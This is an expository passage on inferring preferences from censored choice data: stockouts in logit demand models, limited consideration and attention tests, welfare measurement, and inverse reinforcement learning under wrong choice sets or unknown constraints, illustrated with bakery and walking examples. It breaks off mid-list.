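The calculation grows quickly when several products run out in the same period, because they could have run out in many different sequences. Wang and colleagues note that Conlon and Mortimer found direct calculation feasible when up to three products run out. Musalem and colleagues instead use a program that samples possible sequences of the day's purchases. For each sequence, it works out what each customer could still have bought and updates its estimates of taste, then tries other sequences, favoring the more probable ones. The method handles many simultaneous stockouts and lets tastes differ between customers, but it is slow. When Wang and colleagues tested a later sampler of this kind on ten products, it took two and a half to ten minutes.

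### An exact formula for the logit model

Wang and colleagues found a way to avoid the orders. They give each product an imaginary clock that rings at random, at an average rate equal to the product's weight, and give buying nothing a clock with a rate of 1. Each ring stands for one customer's choice. Once a product has sold out, its rings no longer count. Among the clocks that still count, the chance that a given clock rings next is its rate divided by their total rate, which is the logit formula. The clocks therefore produce purchases with the same probabilities as a line of customers would.

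The advantage is that the clocks run independently. At any moment $\tau$ on this artificial time scale, the probability of the whole day's record is a product with one factor for each clock. As in the censored likelihood for a single product, the factor is the probability of exactly the observed sales $x_j$ if stock remains, and of at least the opening stock $c_j$ if the product has sold out. Nobody knows which $\tau$ corresponds to closing time, so the formula integrates over all of them:

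$$L = \Big(1+\sum_{\text{stock left}} w_j\Big)\int_0^\infty P(N_0=m)\prod_{\text{stock left}}P(N_j=x_j)\prod_{\text{sold out}}P(N_j\ge c_j)\,d\tau$$

Here $m$ is the number of people who bought nothing, and $N_0$ and $N_j$ are Poisson counts with means $\tau$ and $w_j\tau$. The integral gives the average time the clocks spend at these totals, and the factor in front converts that time into the probability of reaching them. If the seller doesn't know $m$, a slightly longer formula allows for every possible value and still has only one integral.

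The exact method evaluates one integral per period, however many products sell out. Wang and colleagues used it to estimate weights for 2,000 products from 2,000 periods in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. In smaller simulations with known visitor numbers, a logit model that assumed every product was in stock typically misestimated the weights by about 13% when a quarter of products sold out per period and about 27% when half did, and more data did not reduce these errors. With 500 periods, the exact method's errors were between 2.5 and 4%.

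Not knowing the number of visitors makes estimates less accurate, even with an exact formula. In one setting with 50 products and 500 periods, it raised the error from about 3% to 28% when a quarter of the products ran out. When half the products ran out, the error without that number was only 10%. Stockouts help because the shift in sales after a product runs out makes it possible to separate the number of visitors from their tastes. A seller with a single product has no such shift to observe, and can estimate only the number of visitors multiplied by the chance that each one buys.

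The data must also include periods in which products did not sell out. If the baker has a record of only one day, and rye sold out that day, the likelihood keeps rising as rye's weight grows, so the weight has no best estimate. She needs days with rye left over to limit how large the estimate can get.

### A bias that full records do not remove

According to Wang and colleagues, Liu, Rusmevichientong and Wang (2026) show that the usual estimates of choice probabilities are still biased even when the seller records every choice and every sellout, because customers' own purchases determine when a product sells out. Liu and coauthors' remedy is to drop each purchase that triggers a stockout.

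For example, suppose the baker puts out two rye loaves a day, each customer takes one with probability one half, and enough people come that both loaves sell. Each day she estimates this probability by dividing two by the number of customers who had the chance to buy rye. If the first two customers both take a loaf, she gets 100%, and if the second loaf goes to the fourth customer, she gets 50%. Her estimates average 61%, because the count always stops on a purchase. If she leaves out the last purchase and the customer who made it, the average is exactly 50%.

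With only one loaf a day, the uncorrected average would be 69%. A baker who cut her stock from two loaves to one and compared the daily averages would conclude that rye had become more popular. She could also avoid the error by dividing total purchases by total customers over many days, since the bias in this example comes from averaging daily rates that are each based on very few customers.

### When substitution does not follow the logit pattern

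The clocks reproduce the logit formula only because a stockout, under that formula, leaves the ratios between the remaining options' choice probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues doubt that more flexible choice models have an equally simple likelihood. Vulcano and colleagues' simpler method relies on the same property to estimate how many people switched.

Suppose white is a closer substitute for rye than the logit model allows, and of the 25 people who want rye in the morning but find none, 20 buy white and only 5 leave. The bakery now sells 32.5 white loaves before noon. Given the correct market share, expectation–maximization still finds weights of 2 and 1, but it attributes the extra white sales to there being 65 morning customers instead of 50. It therefore estimates daily first-choice demand for rye at 57.5 instead of 50. The baker couldn't detect the error from the sales, because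 some number of customers would fit any morning total.

If she counts everyone who comes in, the error appears in the weights instead. The best-fitting logit model gives rye a weight of 2.5 and white a weight of 1.5. In a month of punctual deliveries, it would have given them 2 and 1. She would conclude that people had come to like white 50% more, although only the delivery time had changed.

She can notice this from the count, because under the logit model the ratio of buyers of white to people who leave should be the same whether or not rye is on the shelf. The two groups are equal in the afternoon, but in the morning 32.5 people buy white and 17.5 leave. Either substitution does not follow the logit pattern or the morning customers have different tastes. To find out which, she could take rye off the shelf on randomly chosen afternoons. Conlon and Mortimer ran experiments of this type in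 *Effects of Product Availability*. They removed best-selling products from vending machines and found that many customers switched to other products.

The analyst also has to decide which products compete with each other, and a good fit may not show whether she got this right. Vulcano and colleagues applied their method to 337 bookings on an airline route with two flights a day. Assuming travelers chose between the two flights, they estimated first-choice demand at 613 bookings. Assuming each flight had its own customers, they estimated it at 1,597. For one $279 fare, the two estimates were 128 and 735. Both versions passed a statistical test of fit to the observed bookings.

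## Telling a rejected option from one that was never noticed

Stock records show what a customer could have bought, but not what the customer noticed. Suppose the baker adds a seeded loaf and puts it on the bottom shelf. It never sells out, and 10 of her 100 daily customers buy it. Perhaps the other 90 have seen it and don't want it, in which case she should bake less of it. Or perhaps most of them have never seen it, and she should move it to eye level.

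### Choice in two stages

Economists model this as a choice in two stages. A customer first forms a consideration set $C$ and then chooses from it as if nothing else were there. If $\pi(C)$ is the probability that she considers exactly the set $C$, the probability that she picks product $j$ is

$$P(j)=\sum_{C\,\ni\, j}\pi(C)\,P(j\mid C).$$

The sum runs over every set that contains $j$. The logit formula can give $P(j\mid C)$, with $C$ in place of the full choice set. Buying nothing is always an option.

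If the seeded loaf were the only product, the sum would have a single term: the chance $\varphi$ that she notices the loaf, times the chance $w/(w+1)$ that she then buys it. High liking with low awareness gives the same share as low liking with full awareness:

| | Chance of noticing | Weight | Share who buy | Share who would buy if all noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked but overlooked | 20% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
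| Seen but rejected | 100% | 1/9 | 10% | 10% |

The same ambiguity affects changes over time. If sales fell from 50 a day to 10, customers might want the loaf less, or a new display might be hiding it.

More products make the problem harder, since ten products can form 1,024 consideration sets. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) proves that without restrictions on attention, some mix of tastes and attention fits any pattern of choices. The baker therefore needs more data or more assumptions.

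### Measuring attention or shifting it

She could ask customers at the door whether they saw the seeded loaf. If 20 did and 10 of them bought it, half of those who noticed it wanted it. Researchers have used both surveys like this and eye-tracking. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl caution in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021) that many such methods measure the inputs to attention rather than consideration itself. A camera can record that a customer looked at the loaf, but not whether the customer thought about buying it.

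Another approach is to find something that affects attention but not liking. Suppose the baker moves the loaf to eye level and sales rise from 10 to 30. If shelf height doesn't change how much people like the bread, three times as many customers now notice it, so at most a third of customers noticed it before. Some economists have treated advertising the same way. The weak point is the assumption about liking, because an advertisement can make people want a product they already knew, and customers may think the baker puts her best bread at eye level.

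A variable that affects how much people like an option, but not whether they notice it, can also help distinguish rejected options from unnoticed ones. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) shows that, for choices among risky options, such a variable can reveal the distribution of preferences under almost any process of attention, provided it varies enough. Price is the obvious candidate, but it may also affect attention, because a customer may look at more of the other loaves when her usual one becomes expensive.

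### Taking options away

Stockouts provide a different kind of evidence. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models a person who notices each option with its own fixed probability and picks her favorite among those she notices. Suppose a customer notices rye 80% of the time and white 50% of the time, independently, and prefers rye. She buys nothing only when she notices neither.

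| On the shelf | Buys rye | Buys white | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Rye only | 80% | – | 20% |
| White only | – | 50% | 50% |

She buys white five times as often when rye is unavailable, but removing white does not change how often she buys rye, so she must prefer rye. The last two rows also give the chance that she notices each loaf. Manzini and Mariotti prove that this kind of choice data uniquely determines both preferences and attention, but their proof requires choices from nearly every combination of products, and few shops have that data.

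For *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), Aguiar and colleagues collected 12,297 choices among lotteries from 2,135 people online. Across the sample, people faced every possible combination of the lotteries. To understand the lotteries, participants had to solve a simple mental task. Each participant did the task at three levels of difficulty, from hardest to easiest, while the lotteries stayed the same. The instructions did not mention that the lotteries were the same. Participants could also choose a default that was worse than the other options but took no effort to understand.

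Only the effort changed, so a sound method should find the same preferences at every level. Aguiar and colleagues tested the standard model, in which people consider every option and differ only in taste. When they tested the hardest and easiest levels separately, the model fitted the choices at each, but only with different distributions of preferences. An analyst who relied on it would have reported a change in preferences when only attention had changed. The model didn't fit the choices at the middle level at all.

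A model of limited attention did better. It applies the logit formula to consideration sets instead of products, and gives a weight to every set that the available options can form. With this model, Aguiar and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same at all three levels and only attention differed. They estimate that at the hardest level, limited attention led 24% of people to make a worse choice than they could have, compared with 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest.

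Failing to reject stable preferences does not prove that they were stable. But the same data were enough to reject stable preferences under the standard model, so the test was not too weak to find anything. The experiment is also a reason for caution about Manzini and Mariotti's simpler assumption that people notice each option independently. Even allowing for differences in taste, that model was rejected at every level except the hardest.

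### The symmetry test

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method needs only data on choices and prices. Suppose every customer buys white or rye bread, and takes white out of habit unless she looks at both. One customer in five looks at both, and half of those choose rye, so rye has 10% of sales.

If every customer looked at both breads, only the difference in price would matter, so raising the price of white by 50 cents would move as many customers to rye as lowering the price of rye by 50 cents. When some customers buy white out of habit, raising its price also makes more of them stop and look at the rye.

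| | Share who look | Share of those who choose rye | Rye's share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Rye 50 cents cheaper | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| White 50 cents dearer | 30% | 60% | 18% |

The baker sees only the last column. But the price difference is the same in the last two rows, so the ratio of 18 to 12 must come from attention, which has grown by half. For small price changes, with $\mu$ as the chance that a customer looks, $s$ for shares of sales, 0 for the habitual choice and $j$ for another product, the rule is

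$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0}=\frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0}-\frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right].$$

The bracket compares how strongly each product's sales respond to the other's price. Under full attention the two responses are equal, so the bracket is zero.

The rule gives only the proportional change in attention. A rise from 40% to 60% would fit the table as well as one from 20% to 30%, if those who look were half as likely to choose rye. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone looks once the usual product is expensive enough. The baker could raise both prices together, keeping the price difference fixed. If rye's share climbs from 10% and levels off at 50%, a fifth of customers were looking at the start. If she instead assumes that attention follows a logistic curve, two price levels are enough.

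A second version of the method drops the habitual choice and gives each product its own chance of being noticed, based on its price and other features. A third version combines the first two.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl checked the second version in a laboratory, where they knew which goods people had seen. Each of 149 Yale students made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Every screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and a good was more likely to appear when its price was higher. They then tested the method without using the data on which goods had been on the screens.

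A standard logit model that assumed all ten goods were always visible estimated that each extra dollar of price lowered a good's utility by 0.05. The estimate based on the goods actually shown was 0.17, and the consideration model's was 0.20 or 0.16, depending on the fitting method. The standard model also ranked a good that appeared on only 18% of screens far below one that appeared on 70%, although students liked the rarer good slightly more when they could see it. The consideration model ranked the two correctly, but with a wide margin of error because the data contained so few choices.

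This check favors the method, because the screens followed the same rule of attention that the model assumes. In an earlier version of the paper, Abaluck and Adams (2017) concede that "the game is rigged". That version also includes a test on hotel searches from the booking site Expedia, which had shown some users the hotels in random order. Using 2,441 searches that ended in a booking, the standard model estimated that users valued a move from tenth place to first about as much as $80 off a $160 room. The consideration model attributed the effect to attention instead. It estimated that 22% of users considered the hotel in tenth place and 53% the one in first, and that position had almost no effect on how much users liked a hotel.

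A random order should produce this result, unless users assumed the hotels at the top were better. Expedia had not told them the order was random. When Abaluck and Adams included 20 hotels instead of ten, or added the option of not booking, position did affect liking, but its estimated value was at least 75% smaller than in the standard model.

In Medicare Part D, the US prescription-drug insurance program for older people, 94% of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's sample kept their plan from the year before. They might dislike the trouble of getting used to a new plan, or they might never have looked at one. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums, an asymmetry that inattention would produce. The consideration model estimates that only 15% of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year. Allowing for this inattention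 lowers the estimated cost of getting used to a new plan to $287, from $1,224 in a model that assumes full attention.

The two models give different predictions for a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. The model that assumes full attention predicts that everyone would immediately return to their old plan, while the consideration model predicts that 96% of those moved would stay. Moving everyone who was not already in the cheapest plan would bring an average gain of only $46, but moving only the 24% who would save more than the cost of adjusting would bring those people an average of $479. These figures come from simulations of a policy that no one had tried, and the gain from moving everyone could become a loss if the change forced people to spend effort reviewing their plans.

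### Asymmetry without inattention

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, give an example in which the test finds inattention where there is none. Everyone considers three options, the third of which is free. Let $m$ be the money a person has left after paying. Her utilities are

$$U_1=(1+\lambda)m+\varepsilon_1,\qquad U_2=m+\varepsilon_2,\qquad U_3=m+\varepsilon_3,$$

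where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random differences in taste that lead to logit choice. If $\lambda$ is positive, leftover money is worth more to someone who picks option 1. That option might be a games console, for which leftover money buys games. A dollar on the price of option 1 then hurts its buyers more than a dollar on option 2 hurts the buyers of option 2. With $q_1$ and $q_2$ as the shares who choose each option, the responses to each other's price are

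$$\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial p_2}=q_1q_2,\qquad \frac{\partial q_2}{\partial p_1}=(1+\lambda)\,q_1q_2.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the second response is 1.5 times as large as the first. An analyst who treated option 1 as the habitual choice would conclude that its price makes people consider other options, even though everyone was already considering every option. The responses differ because, when $\lambda$ is positive, people's choices also depend on how much money they have (an income effect).

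The symmetry test rules out this case by assuming that a dollar matters equally whatever a person buys. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that this is a substantive assumption. It is plausible for bread, since buying a loaf hardly changes what a leftover dollar is worth, but less so for cars or insurance. With many products, an analyst can also check whether the pattern of asymmetries looks like inattention. Ten products give 45 pairs to compare, and at most ten changes in attention must account for the asymmetries in all of them. In the laboratory data, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl could reject a full-attention model with a separate price effect for each good, the kind in Bhattacharya and Martin's example, but could not reject their own model. This check is impossible with only two products, because there is only one pair to compare.

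The test can also miss inattention. Bhattacharya and Martin show that without income effects, the responses stay symmetric whenever the set of options each person considers does not change with prices. If only one customer in five notices the seeded loaf, regardless of the price of any loaf, the baker will find symmetry and may wrongly conclude that everyone has seen it.

### What a price rise costs people

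Bhattacharya and Martin's main result is that one can sometimes measure how much a price change hurts people without knowing whether they reject an option or overlook it. Each person's loss is the amount of money that would make her as well off as she was before the price change.

Suppose the price of rye rises by $1, and the baker wants to know how many customers 40 cents would fully compensate. She can imagine that rye rises by only 40 cents and every customer receives 40 cents. Buying rye would then leave a customer exactly as well off as buying it at the old price, while buying anything else would leave her with 40 cents more than before. A customer who still picks rye prefers it at the old price to any alternative plus 40 cents, so 40 cents would not make up for the full dollar increase. For a customer who picks something else, 40 cents would be enough. If 30 of 100 customers would still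 buy rye, 30 need more than 40 cents and the other 70 need 40 cents or less.

With $p$ as the old price of rye and $y$ as income, the share of customers whose loss is greater than $a$ is

$$\Pr(\text{loss}>a)=q_{\text{rye}}(p+a,\;y+a)\qquad\text{for } 0\le a<1.$$

Adding up these shares over all values of $a$ from 0 to 1 gives the average loss. The calculation uses only demand for rye at various prices and incomes. It allows any income effects and any relationship between what people like and what they notice. The baker still has to estimate that demand, which may require price changes she has never made.

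The result holds because for every model in which people overlook some options, there is another in which they see every option but dislike those same ones too much to ever choose them. Both models imply the same choices at every price and the same losses. So without further assumptions, price changes alone cannot show whether customers overlook the seeded loaf or reject it.

One such assumption is that anyone who noticed the loaf would take it if the subsidy were large enough. As the subsidy grows, the share of customers who take the loaf then approaches the share who notice it. If the baker taped a $20 bill to every seeded loaf and only 20 customers in 100 took one, the other 80 presumably did not notice the loaves, provided the money did not attract attention.

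The two explanations still lead to different predictions about what happens if she moves the loaf to eye level. If customers have overlooked it, up to 40 more will buy it, but if they have rejected it, no one else will. Knowing how much a price rise would cost people does not help her decide whether to move it.

The result also requires each person's consideration set to stay the same when prices change. Bhattacharya and Martin consider this plausible when people choose from a shortlist that takes effort to revise, such as a few private schools that a family has visited. The symmetry test requires the opposite, because it detects attention only when a price change alters it. In the Medicare data, where higher premiums seem to prompt people to consider other plans, the loss formula would not apply as it stands.

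If consideration sets can only shrink as prices rise, as when online shoppers filter out anything above a certain price, the formula still gives bounds on the share of customers a given payment would compensate. Suppose it implies that 40 cents would compensate 70% of customers, and at most 10% of customers lose an option they used to consider. Then the true share is between 60% and 70%. But the average loss has no upper limit, because those few customers may have lost something they valued very highly.

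### When people notice what they like

Many of these methods assume that attention and taste are unrelated. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's models, for instance, require the unobserved influences on the two to be uncorrelated. But people who love seeded bread may search the shelves for it, so the customers who notice a seeded loaf may tend to like it more than other customers would.

Suppose a survey shows that 20 of the baker's 100 customers noticed the loaf, and 10 of them bought it. If those 20 are typical, 50 customers would buy the loaf once all 100 had noticed it. Without that assumption, the other 80 might all want it or all refuse it, so the number who would buy it could be anywhere from 10 to 90. If the baker assumes that the customers who noticed the loaf like it at least as much as the rest do, the range narrows to between 10 and 50.

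Barseghyan and colleagues' work on unobserved choice sets also allows any relationship between attention and taste. They restrict preferences and assume that each person considers at least a minimum number of options. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that this approach covers more kinds of inattention than their own method but does not give a single answer.

In the bakery example, suppose every customer considers at least two of the three options (rye, white and buying nothing). Then nobody chooses her least favorite, because she has always considered a better one. If 40% of customers buy white, the baker can conclude that at most 60% rank it last. If some customers consider only one option, she can't conclude even that, because they may be choosing their least favorite.

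## Inferring goals when the person's options were limited

The examples so far have been single purchases. Many systems learn what people want from longer stretches of behavior, such as a walk or a drive, in which each step changes which steps are possible next. The usual method for such data is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recorded behavior to estimate a reward function, a numerical scoring of outcomes that represents what the person wants.

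Suppose a man walks to the station every morning and always takes the path around a lawn. The path takes five minutes, and cutting across the lawn would take four. He may dislike walking on grass, or there may be a low fence that the camera recording him does not pick up. If there is a fence, the record has an observation failure, because it omits that he could not have crossed.

### A dislike of grass or a fence

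Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it has since converged with a branch of economics in which researchers had been estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. One early system learned from the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of trips outside its training data. A much larger one, from 2024, learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

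A common version applies the logit formula to whole paths instead of products. If $F$ is the set of paths the person could have taken and $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along path $\xi$, the probability of that path is

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'\in F}e^{\beta R(\xi')}}.$$

A fence removes paths from $F$, just as a stockout removes products from a shopper's options, while disliking grass lowers $R$ for the paths that cross it.

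Suppose each minute of walking reduces reward by one unit, and $\beta = 1$. A man who doesn't mind grass and has no fence in his way would cross on 73% of mornings. If he dislikes crossing grass as much as two extra minutes of walking, he would cross on 27%, and the chance of twenty mornings without a crossing is about one in 500, so the record makes a mild dislike unlikely. But if he dislikes it as much as six extra minutes, he would cross less than once in a hundred mornings, and twenty mornings are too few to distinguish that dislike from a fence.

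| Share of mornings on which he crosses | Strong dislike, no fence | No dislike, fence |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.7% | 0% |
| Someone takes down any fence | 0.7% | 73% |
| Repairs lengthen the path to 15 minutes | 99.3% | 0% |

The two explanations fit the same walks but lead to nearly opposite predictions when something changes. If the city removes the fence, a planner who had assumed the man took his route because he liked it would see no reason to pave a shortcut.

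Whether a machine learns a constraint or a penalty matters when it has to act on what it has learned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two routes worth 10 and 9, where an expert always takes the route worth 9. Either the better route is off limits, or something on it carries a penalty of more than 1, say 1.5. If the expert's route is worth only 8 in a new place, a machine that has learned the penalty will take the other route, since 10 − 1.5 is more than 8, while a machine that has learned the constraint will still avoid that route. If the expert avoided it because of a danger that no gain in reward could justify, only the machine with the constraint stays safe.

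### Assuming the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person could have chosen. In its example, a shop has two packs of peanuts. One is expensive with flashy packaging, and the other is cheap and dull but holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

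The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function $\theta$. When it sees her choose $c$ from what it takes to be the choice set $C$, it updates by

$$P(\theta\mid c,C)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}\;P(\theta).$$

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she likes flashy packs (reward 2 for the flashy pack, 0 for the dull one) or wants cheap peanuts (reward 0 for the flashy pack, 2 for the dull one). With $\beta = 1$ and both packs in $C$, one purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability that she likes flashy packs from 50% to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. If the robot knew that she noticed only the flashy pack, the fraction would equal 1 under both hypotheses, and the probability would stay at 50% however often she bought it.

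Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes by two features. The first is whether the best option overall was available to the person (A) or was only in the set of options the robot assumed she had (B). The second is whether the robot's set leaves out some of her options (1), adds options she did not have (2), or does both (3). There is no class B1, because a set of only her options cannot contain one she lacked.

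Freedman and colleagues compared the classes by simulation in four gridworlds, maps of 20 by 20 squares. A path starts in one corner and ends at a goal in the opposite corner or after 35 steps. Some squares contain lava, and the reward depends on the lava crossed, the number of steps and reaching the goal, which is worth 2. The robot is given the goal's value but has to infer the other two weights. For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets per map. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own set, and the robot inferred the weights from that path using its own, mistaken set. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than one using the correct set, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

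| Class | Robot's set compared with the person's | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Available to her | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | Available to her | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Available to her | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | Unavailable to her | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | Unavailable to her | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often did not change what the robot did. The high mean in B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of the mean over 24 runs.

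Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, provided she would demonstrate the same path from either set. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

The robot's inference goes disastrously wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot thinks she chose from. Suppose a customer finds only a stale loaf and a burnt one, and takes the stale one. A robot that thinks she chose between stale and fresh infers that she prefers stale bread. If its set had also included the burnt loaf, it would at least have learned that she prefers stale to burnt. In the gridworlds, a simulated person with two bad paths took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that path and several shorter, safer ones, but not the worse path she had rejected. It inferred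 that she preferred long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth.

In a fifth gridworld, Freedman and colleagues modeled a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the place to finish. All of those paths went through lava. The robot assumed the person was also considering another path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Including that path led to a regret of 0.666.

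### Large choice sets and empty shelves

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming a large choice set, since this makes class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. Almost all of the benefit comes from avoiding B3, because the average gain in A2 is close to zero.

In a stockout, however, the mistake is to assume the large set. If a customer's favorite is rye and it has sold out, a robot that keeps rye in the assumed set is in class B2 rather than A2, because the best option was not available to her. The baker's analyst made the same error by assuming that the late-arriving rye was on the shelf all day. Stockouts also tend to remove the options people like best, while the gridworld sets were random, so the simulated averages do not show how often each class would occur in a shop.

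Class B2 can also produce the worst case, but only when the person has one option left. Her choice can then be the worst in the robot's set. When she has at least two options, she always turns down something worse, which the robot's larger set also includes. The peanut shopper has only one option, as does a customer who finds the bakery's shelves empty and leaves with nothing.

Assuming too small a set of options has the advantage that the robot can discover the mistake. If it assumes that rye has sold out and then sees someone buy rye, it has observed something it had ruled out. Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on some safe behavior. A set that is too large never produces such a warning, because everything the customer does is in it.

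The robot should use stock records when they exist. When they don't, it can average over the choice sets the person might have had, as the two-stage models of attention do. If there is an even chance that the peanut shopper saw the dull pack, one flashy purchase raises the probability that she likes flashy packs to 63% instead of 88%. Further purchases help only if she might notice the dull pack on some trips and not on others. If she either sees it every time or never does, the probability is still 63% after three flashy purchases.

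### Inferring the fence

Another approach is to estimate the constraints themselves. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the reward is known and search for the constraints that best explain why people did not choose paths with higher reward.

Ruling out some paths makes the remaining ones more probable, as removing a product does in the logit formula. The recorded walks therefore become most probable when the constraint rules out as much as possible of what the person would otherwise have done, without ruling out anything he did. Taken literally, this would forbid everything he never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one small constraint at a time:

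1. From the known reward, calculate how likely an unconstrained person would be to enter each place, take each action or encounter each feature of the map.
2. Discard every candidate that appears in a recorded path.
3. Forbid the most likely of the rest.
4. Recalculate, and stop when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded paths.

Suppose the man could also take an eight-minute road to the station. If only time matters to him, he should cross the lawn on 72% of mornings, take the path on 27% and use the road on 1%. He always takes the path. Forbidding the lawn in the model raises the predicted share for the path to 95%. Forbidding the road as well would raise it only to 100%, which is too small a gain to pass the threshold that Scobee and Sastry used in their examples. He would rarely take the road even if it were open, so the method does not infer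 that it is closed.

Scobee and Sastry tested this method on 16 volunteers walking across a room. They first used walks through the empty room to estimate a reward based on distance. Then they put an obstacle on the floor and applied the method to the new walks. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but also marked three free squares as blocked.

The result depends heavily on the known reward. If the volunteers had come to dislike the middle of the floor between the two recordings, the method would have reported an obstacle there, because constraint inference holds taste fixed and attributes every change in behavior to a barrier. A demand model that assumes every product is in stock makes the opposite error by treating the effects of missing products as changes in taste.

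Later work removed other restrictions but usually still took the reward as given. Scobee and Sastry's method needs a map divided into squares, and if anyone walks across the lawn even once, it can never infer a fence there. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of forbidden squares with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed, so the method also works for continuous movement. In their example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is sitting on the shorter one. The simulator contains no lion, but the machine can learn from the expert's detour to avoid that bridge. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, allow constraints that hold only on average, such as a limit on energy use that some trips exceed. They still take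 the reward as given because it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both.

Some methods estimate the reward and the constraint together. Liu and colleagues explain that infinitely many combinations of the two can fit the same behavior, so these methods need further assumptions. One method specifies in advance which features belong to the task, uses them to explain as much of the behavior as possible, and treats the remainder as a constraint. If walking time is the only task feature, the method treats the man's dislike of grass as part of the constraint, together with any fence. That label depends on which features the analyst listed, so it can't be used to determine whether there is a fence.

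Watching people do several tasks helps locate a constraint. If people bound for the station, the school and the shops would all save time by crossing the same patch of ground, and none of them does, that is probably not a coincidence, although a shared dislike of the patch would produce the same behavior as a constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines tasks in this way, but still takes the reward for each task as known.

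### The same person under different constraints

Watching one person while the constraints change provides a different kind of evidence. If the man crosses the grass when repairs lengthen the path to 15 minutes, there was no fence, and crossing is probably no worse for him than 11 extra minutes of walking. If he still goes around, either there is a fence or he dislikes crossing more than the extra walk. Longer detours can show that his dislike would have to be even stronger to explain his choice, but they can never prove that there is a fence. Taking down any fence is a better test. If he then cuts across on most mornings, he had little objection to walking on grass.

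Changes in the environment also help with a more technical problem. Even if the analyst knows every constraint, many reward functions produce the same behavior. Let $h$ give any number to each situation $s$, and let $p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, then replacing the true reward $r$ with

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

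leaves behavior unchanged. Suppose a learned reward adds 3 points for turning left at a gate and, ignoring discounting, takes 3 away on the next stretch of path. The two cancel, so they do not affect anyone's route today. If builders then reroute the left turn into a dead end, the bonus remains but the deduction no longer follows. A robot using this reward could walk into the dead end.

Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The differences must affect the choice in question, so new paving on a distant street would not help determine the man's view of grass. The proof also requires his reward to be the same in both environments. If a year of walking around the lawn has made him fond of the path, his behavior after the fence comes down does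 not show what he wanted before.

When economists have data from only one environment, they often assume that they know the reward of one action in every situation. For example, a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, sets the reward for quitting at zero. This is riskier than setting the weight of buying nothing to 1 in the logit model. In a model of decisions over time, a wrong value for quitting can still fit the observed choices perfectly but lead to wrong predictions for a new environment. Some predictions are still safe because they are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices.

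A false belief can cause the same confusion as a real fence. The man may go around the lawn because he wrongly thinks it is fenced on the far side. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from behavior if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers needed this assumption to estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

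### Goals and limits on rationality

All these methods assume that people mostly choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the person's complete behavior $\pi$ cannot rule out any reward function, because for every $R$ some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$.

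The man's walk fits each of these descriptions:

- He wants to get to the station soon, dislikes grass and plans well.
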